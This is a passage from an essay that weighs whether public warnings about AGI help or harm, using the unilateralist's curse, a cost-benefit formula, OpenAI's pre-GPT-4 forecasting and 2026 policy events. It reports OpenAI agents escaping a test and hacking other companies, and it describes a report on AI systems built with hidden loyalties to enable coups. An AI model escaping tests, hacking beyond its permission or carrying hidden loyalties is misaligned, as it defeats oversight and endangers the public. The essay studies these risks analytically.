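Even if silence were best, it would be hard to maintain when many people could break it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for the group, but each makes some error in judging whether the action would help. If they all act on their own judgement, whoever has the highest estimate of the action's benefit decides for the whole group, and in a large group that estimate is likely to be too high.

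With AGI, the action could be a public warning. The person who expects the most good from speaking out may well be the one most pessimistic about AGI, because he thinks people urgently need to know.

In one of their examples, the action has a true value of −1, so it does harm. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. If there are N people and each has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is

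1 − (1 − p)^N.

The second column of the table shows the result of this formula for groups of different sizes. In the third column, each person is more cautious and speaks only if the value of speaking seems to be at least 1.

| People who could speak | Chance that someone speaks if each requires a value above 0 | Chance if each requires a value of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
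| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 90% |

The curse is a reason for each person to hold back more than her own judgement suggests. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more in a case where the action is as likely to be good as bad and everybody follows the same policy. If two people can act, each should do so only if the value seems to be at least 0.54, and this threshold rises to 1 with four people. A person deciding whether to publish a warning should ask why nobody else with the same knowledge has done so, and consider that they may have had good reasons.

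The last row shows why a group is unlikely to stay silent. Even if each of a hundred people is much more cautious than their own estimate suggests, one of them will probably still speak. They would need to be even more cautious to stay silent, and by the 2010s far more than a hundred people could have warned the public about AGI. The errors in the model are independent, whereas people who worried about AGI had often read the same essays. If they made the same mistakes, the group would behave more like a smaller one, but discussion would be less likely to correct those mistakes.

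In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that fission could produce a chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on an atomic bomb and told colleagues in Britain. Bostrom and colleagues say that this triggered the British bomb project, though Frisch and Peierls's 1940 argument also played a large part. Other physicists had made the same discovery as Rotblat, so the idea would have stayed secret only if all of them had kept silent.

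Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position act alone less often, and suggest several ways to do this. People could share their reasoning before deciding, but if the reasoning is itself the hazard, sharing it does some of the harm they are trying to avoid. They could also take a vote, or each imagine how a vote would go and act on the result.

It is hard to decide who should vote on whether to warn people about AGI. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it may be wrong to count only the people able to act when millions of others will feel the effects. AGI could affect everyone alive, but people who have never heard of a danger can't vote on whether to keep quiet about it. AI safety researchers voting alone might have chosen discretion, while a group that included Kurzweil's readers would probably have chosen to talk.

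They also consider the objection that defiant individuals have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such individuals' successes better than their failures, and that in the past other pressures may have made people too timid. A person who wanted to talk about AGI in 2005 risked looking like a crank, and that pressure towards silence may have offset some of the curse.

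Collective restraint can work when the group is small. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to halt recombinant DNA research, and the halt lasted until they settled on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Restraint is harder with AGI because anyone can write about it, whereas recombinant DNA research required a laboratory.

A careful person gains less by staying silent when somebody else is likely to speak anyway. The investor will probably hear about AGI's power from an enthusiast, so sp is higher than it seemed, and a warning would do less harm than the first calculation suggested. The curse is therefore a better argument for withholding technical discoveries that only a few people know than for keeping quiet about an idea that was already in films and popular books.

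### How much quiet the hazard justified before 2022

The fear of advertising AGI justified some discretion before 2022, mainly towards rich and powerful people who did not yet take AGI seriously. Hardly any investors took it seriously in 2010, and money from a single investor could affect who built AGI and how soon, as Thiel's did. The Singularity Institute's supporters had good reason to be more careful about introducing AGI companies to investors, because the introductions did more to help the companies than to explain the danger.

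That reason weakened as AGI became more respectable. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the heads of other large technology companies already knew that advanced AI might be valuable. Many government officials still hadn't thought about it, so discretion towards them made sense for longer, though it was often better to explain the danger to them fully.

The hazard gave much less reason to avoid talking to students and researchers, the people most likely to make AGI safer. It gave almost no support to the taboo Grace described. A proposal to slow AI draws attention to its danger, and the companies that would have had to slow down already knew how powerful it might become.

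Someone who thinks DeepMind and OpenAI brought a catastrophe years closer could reject this judgement. On that view, the harm from convincing Musk and a few others might be thousands of times greater than the good from convincing anyone else, so staying silent would have been better. This depends on how much later AGI would have arrived without those companies, and on how much use people would have made of the extra time if few of them knew about the danger. To keep the argument from Musk, Bostrom would have had to leave *Superintelligence* unpublished, and future safety researchers would not have had it either.

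## Whether the concern ended once AI's abilities became visible

The case for discretion before 2022 depended on listeners not having noticed that AI might become powerful. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. A minister could now see that machines could do intellectual work by asking one to draft a speech, without a worried professor having to tell her.

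This suggests that the attention hazard has ended. A warning about AGI does harm by persuading people that AGI would be powerful, but a product persuades them better. Someone who distrusts arguments about the future will still believe in a program that has just fixed their code. If companies advertise AI's power every day, a warning can add little to that belief, though it can still teach people about the danger.

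Spending on AI and the number of people using it support this argument. More than a billion people now use AI. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At that rate, the four companies together spend as much in a minute and a half as Founders Fund paid for half of DeepMind in 2010. Tom's Hardware (2026) put their total for 2025 at about $410 billion. Some of this spending is on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

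*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read the financial part would have learned that AI might be valuable even without the warning.

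### What OpenAI found before it launched GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI studied a similar concern, "acceleration risk", meaning that a launch might set off a race that lowered safety standards, spread bad norms and brought powerful AI sooner. It asked forecasters with good competition records how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

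The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. But OpenAI had learned from its recent launches that quiet publicity does only limited good when a model has new abilities that people can easily try. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description, because OpenAI announced it quietly and users spread the news by posting its answers online.

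OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It gave concern about acceleration as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It didn't wait the further six months that the forecasters thought would help, and it didn't explain why.

The study is weak evidence. OpenAI published no figures for how much either change would have helped, and it described its forecasting methods as experimental. Nobody could check the predictions, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 only once. The company also stood to gain from concluding that keeping quiet did little good. And Google had announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, so the race was under way before GPT-4 came out.

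The point about publicity is still plausible, and it applies even more to outsiders. If a company can't keep attention away from its own product by saying little about it, a critic of the company won't do so by staying silent. The forecast about timing suggests that the product itself attracts the attention, so the way to attract less is to release it later, which only the company can do.

OpenAI also considered GPT-4's effect on other countries and concluded that the model would most probably affect them by increasing demand for competing products. Customers who have seen a good chatbot want one, which gives local companies a reason to build one even if nobody in the country has heard a warning about AGI.

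### When a warning starts to do more good than harm

The rule used earlier to weigh silence gives a more exact answer. The net value of warning one listener is

(1 − sd)B − (1 − sp)H,

where B and H are the good and the harm done by a new believer in AGI's danger and in its power, and sd and sp are the shares who would soon have come to each belief anyway. For an investor in 2010, with B at 1 and H at 3, the result was −1.8.

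Suppose that 90% of such investors would now come to believe in the power without a warning, but only 50% would come to believe in the danger. The value becomes

(1 − 0.5) × 1 − (1 − 0.9) × 3 = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2,

so speaking now does a little more good than harm.

The sign changes only because belief in AI's power has spread further than belief in its danger. Widespread awareness of AI isn't enough to change it. If belief in the danger had spread as far as belief in the power, both shares would be 0.9 and the value would be 0.1 − 0.3, or −0.2. A warning would matter less than in 2010, since it would change fewer minds, but it would still do more harm than good. With sp at 0.9, speaking helps as long as sd is below 0.7.

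The table adds two cases in which the listener's influence has changed. All the numbers are invented, as before.

| Listener | B | H | sd | sp | Net value of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in 2010 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Investor today | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Investor today, both beliefs equally common | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| The same investor, whose money now matters little | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
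| Head of government who could start a crash programme | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The fourth row may be the most realistic for investors. One venture firm could keep DeepMind alive in 2010, but even a billion dollars is now less than 0.2% of what the four big companies plan to spend in a year, so a new wealthy enthusiast does less harm than one did then, whatever he believes.

The last row shows the opposite result. A president who decided to build AGI in 2010 would not have known how, whereas today she could seize chips, data centres and working models. Only one head of government in ten may still need persuading that AI is powerful, but persuading that one could do great harm. B could also be larger for her, since a president who understood the danger could negotiate a treaty. If B rose to 4, the value would be 1.

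Listeners like Karnofsky's friend, who takes in AI's power but misses the danger, can still make a warning do more harm than good. If only half of today's investors understand the part about danger, the warning's benefit falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the total becomes −0.05. More than 60% of them need to understand that part for the warning to do more good than harm.

### Whether belief in the danger really lags behind

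The result depends on sd being well below sp, and surveys support this only in part. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. The Decoder reports that job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that people worried much more often about criminals, terrorists and governments misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

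We would expect that pattern if people had accepted that AI is powerful but not that it could escape its builders' control. Fear that an enemy will misuse AI may even encourage a race to build it. But only 15% of survey respondents trusted AI companies to manage what they had made, and 71% wanted someone else to oversee it, neither of which is a call to build AI faster.

Other research found more fear of losing control. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025 that many Americans worry that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable, while AI insiders are far more optimistic. If so, sd may already be high among voters and lower among the people who build AI. These insiders understand AI's power better than anybody, so they would learn little about it from a warning about danger.

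Both sets of answers also predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. More people probably believe in the danger now. Under the rule, further warnings would therefore be less useful, because fewer people would still need them.

### What most people still don't expect

People can believe a weak or a strong version of "AI is powerful," and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. Anyone who uses a chatbot can see that AI writes good letters and working code. People who warn about AGI make the much stronger claim that AI may soon outdo the best scientists and generals, which no product on sale has demonstrated.

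*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. On tasks that suit AI, 59% of the staff said the work already takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

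Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. Zhou reports that the public's answers imply economic growth of 5.4% a year in 2030, while the employees' answers imply 17.1%, which would double the economy about every four and a half years. Even the lower figure is roughly twice the growth Americans are used to, so the public expects a lot from AI.

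Anthropic's employees chose to work on AI and many own shares in the company, so their forecasts may be too high. But they see the company's models before anyone else does. If they are right, most Americans don't yet believe something true and important about AI's power, and they could still learn it from a warning.

With sp at 0.39 and the other numbers unchanged, the value of warning today's investor falls from 0.2 to about −1.3. However, the survey sampled the general public, few of whom could fund a laboratory. For a voter, with B at 0.1 and H at 0.05, the value is still positive, at about 0.02. The investors and founders who could do real harm probably have expectations closer to those of Anthropic's staff. The concern applies to very influential people who share the public's modest expectations, and these must include some senior officials.

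Bostrom held that talk can also make a known idea more salient, and a person can believe that AI will be powerful without acting on it. An official might tell a pollster that AI will win a Nobel Prize by 2030 and still spend her whole week on pensions. A warning that made AI her top priority would change what she did without changing her beliefs, and sp can't account for that effect.

In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Bostrom had used the same word as the title of a book warning about the technology. Basu reports that Trump also vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expected to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Nothing suggests that he got the word from Bostrom, and AI companies had been using it for years. But thousands of officials will now read it in routine paperwork, without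 an explanation of why Bostrom feared the technology.

### Ideas that are more specific than "AI is powerful"

People who believe in general that AI is powerful still have to work out what to do with it. In April 2025, Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone seizing a state has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and clerks, who may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle. The report describes three ways this could happen. A leader could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him, somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

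Discussing hidden loyalties in AI is much closer to Bostrom's original example than most talk about AGI is, because a would-be dictator does mean harm and is looking for the best method. ChatGPT didn't make the idea of a hidden loyalty common knowledge, so it might still be useful to a reader whose job would let them build one into an AI system.

Under the test that Lewis and colleagues proposed for biology, publishing an idea does little harm if it is easy to discover and the likely wrongdoers are few and skilled. Hardly anyone could carry out such a coup, and a president or the head of an AI company could easily notice without help that machines don't disobey. Hidden loyalties are less obvious, so the report reveals more by describing them.

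Publication helps a much larger number of people who could prevent a coup. Engineers can audit models for hidden loyalties, companies can train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and legislators can insist that no single office controls the most capable systems. They need to do this before anybody attempts a coup, and they can't without knowing what to look for. The report both describes the threat and recommends measures like these, which makes it more useful to defenders than a warning alone. The benefits of publishing this idea seem to outweigh the hazard, though the same reasoning wouldn't justify publishing a manual on how to hide a loyalty from auditors.

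The use of AI to automate AI research is a harder case, because it affects how people see the race. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors. Zhou reports that by August the AI agents inside the company logged six times as many working hours as its employees. An official who reads this may conclude that a small lead could quickly grow into a decisive strategic advantage. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that belief makes the race more dangerous.

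Legislators learn a great deal from such figures, while rival companies learn little because they are already automating their own research. Asking for a limit on automated AI research requires saying that it exists and why it might be so powerful, so silence would mainly have protected the companies from regulation. The figures are riskier on their own, because they make Anthropic look far ahead and don't address who would be in control.

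### What open warning has gained

People who speak openly about the danger saw more progress in 2026 than in any earlier year. Incidents also became more frequent, so it is difficult to tell whether speaking out or the incidents caused the progress, though the order of events helps a little.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and withholds the model |
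| Early June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI; two members of Congress circulate the draft Great American AI Act |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
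| 30 November | Amodei proposes principles for AI legislation |

"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number passed 1,200 by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

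Incidents strongly influenced the timing. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the break-in was the first incident he had felt "viscerally". He had known the arguments about the danger since at least 2015, but it took the break-in to make OpenAI pause its own model training.

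The letter's content owes more to warnings. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' computers, which could have led to a letter about computer security, but the signatories wrote about automated AI development, which had not yet caused any disaster. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky spent years explaining why it might be deadly. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, writing in a statement that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that acceleration might one day be so fast that the world would need to pace it.

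The bills show a similar mixture. *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026) notes that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after the break-in. The break-in is the obvious explanation for the timing. The FRONTIER Act came out on the same day, but its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had taken it from a draft they published about seven weeks earlier, so the break-in can't have inspired the text. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the act's main requirements as independent audits and transparency reports for the largest developers.

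*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in American policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Before that, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. The announcement is hard to classify because it was a company's warning about its own product, but it came with evidence of software flaws that other people could check. It was also the kind of very strong claim about AI's power that people once feared to make. Officials responded by supervising who could use the model, although the announcement could equally have made them want to build a better one.

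By December none of this had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists three major proposals before Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow.

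Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. The one-page White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is weaker than any of the bills. It leaves the companies to police themselves, with outside evaluators and oversight by their boards.

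Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) go further than the accord. They include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and a way to pace the most advanced models. The speed limits might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

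Amodei had worked on AI risk since 2016, so he didn't need an incident to believe in the danger. He writes that he wants to slow down now because AI is overtaking people in one field after another. But in the same essay he rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A reader in Beijing could take that clause as a reason to hurry, and one in Washington could quote it against the limits he proposes. He also admits that Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field, but argues that it helps pull other companies towards safer practices.

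Axios observes that a decade of warnings about AI had not produced a reckoning on this scale. The warnings probably still gave the incidents more impact, because by July 2026 some people inside the companies and in Congress already had an explanation for an AI that escapes its test, and draft plans for responding to one. Without those warnings, the break-in might have been seen as an embarrassing fault in one company's security.

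The letter may also have shown AI builders that their rivals might hold back, which earlier warnings couldn't do. In the incentive model, fear of AGI restrains a builder only if he thinks his rivals might hold back too, and an outsider's warning gives him no evidence of that. "Pacing the Frontier" was signed by people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any of them from slowing down alone. Each company could see that its rivals' staff also wanted a way out of that pressure. No comparable letter has come from Chinese laboratories, but Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
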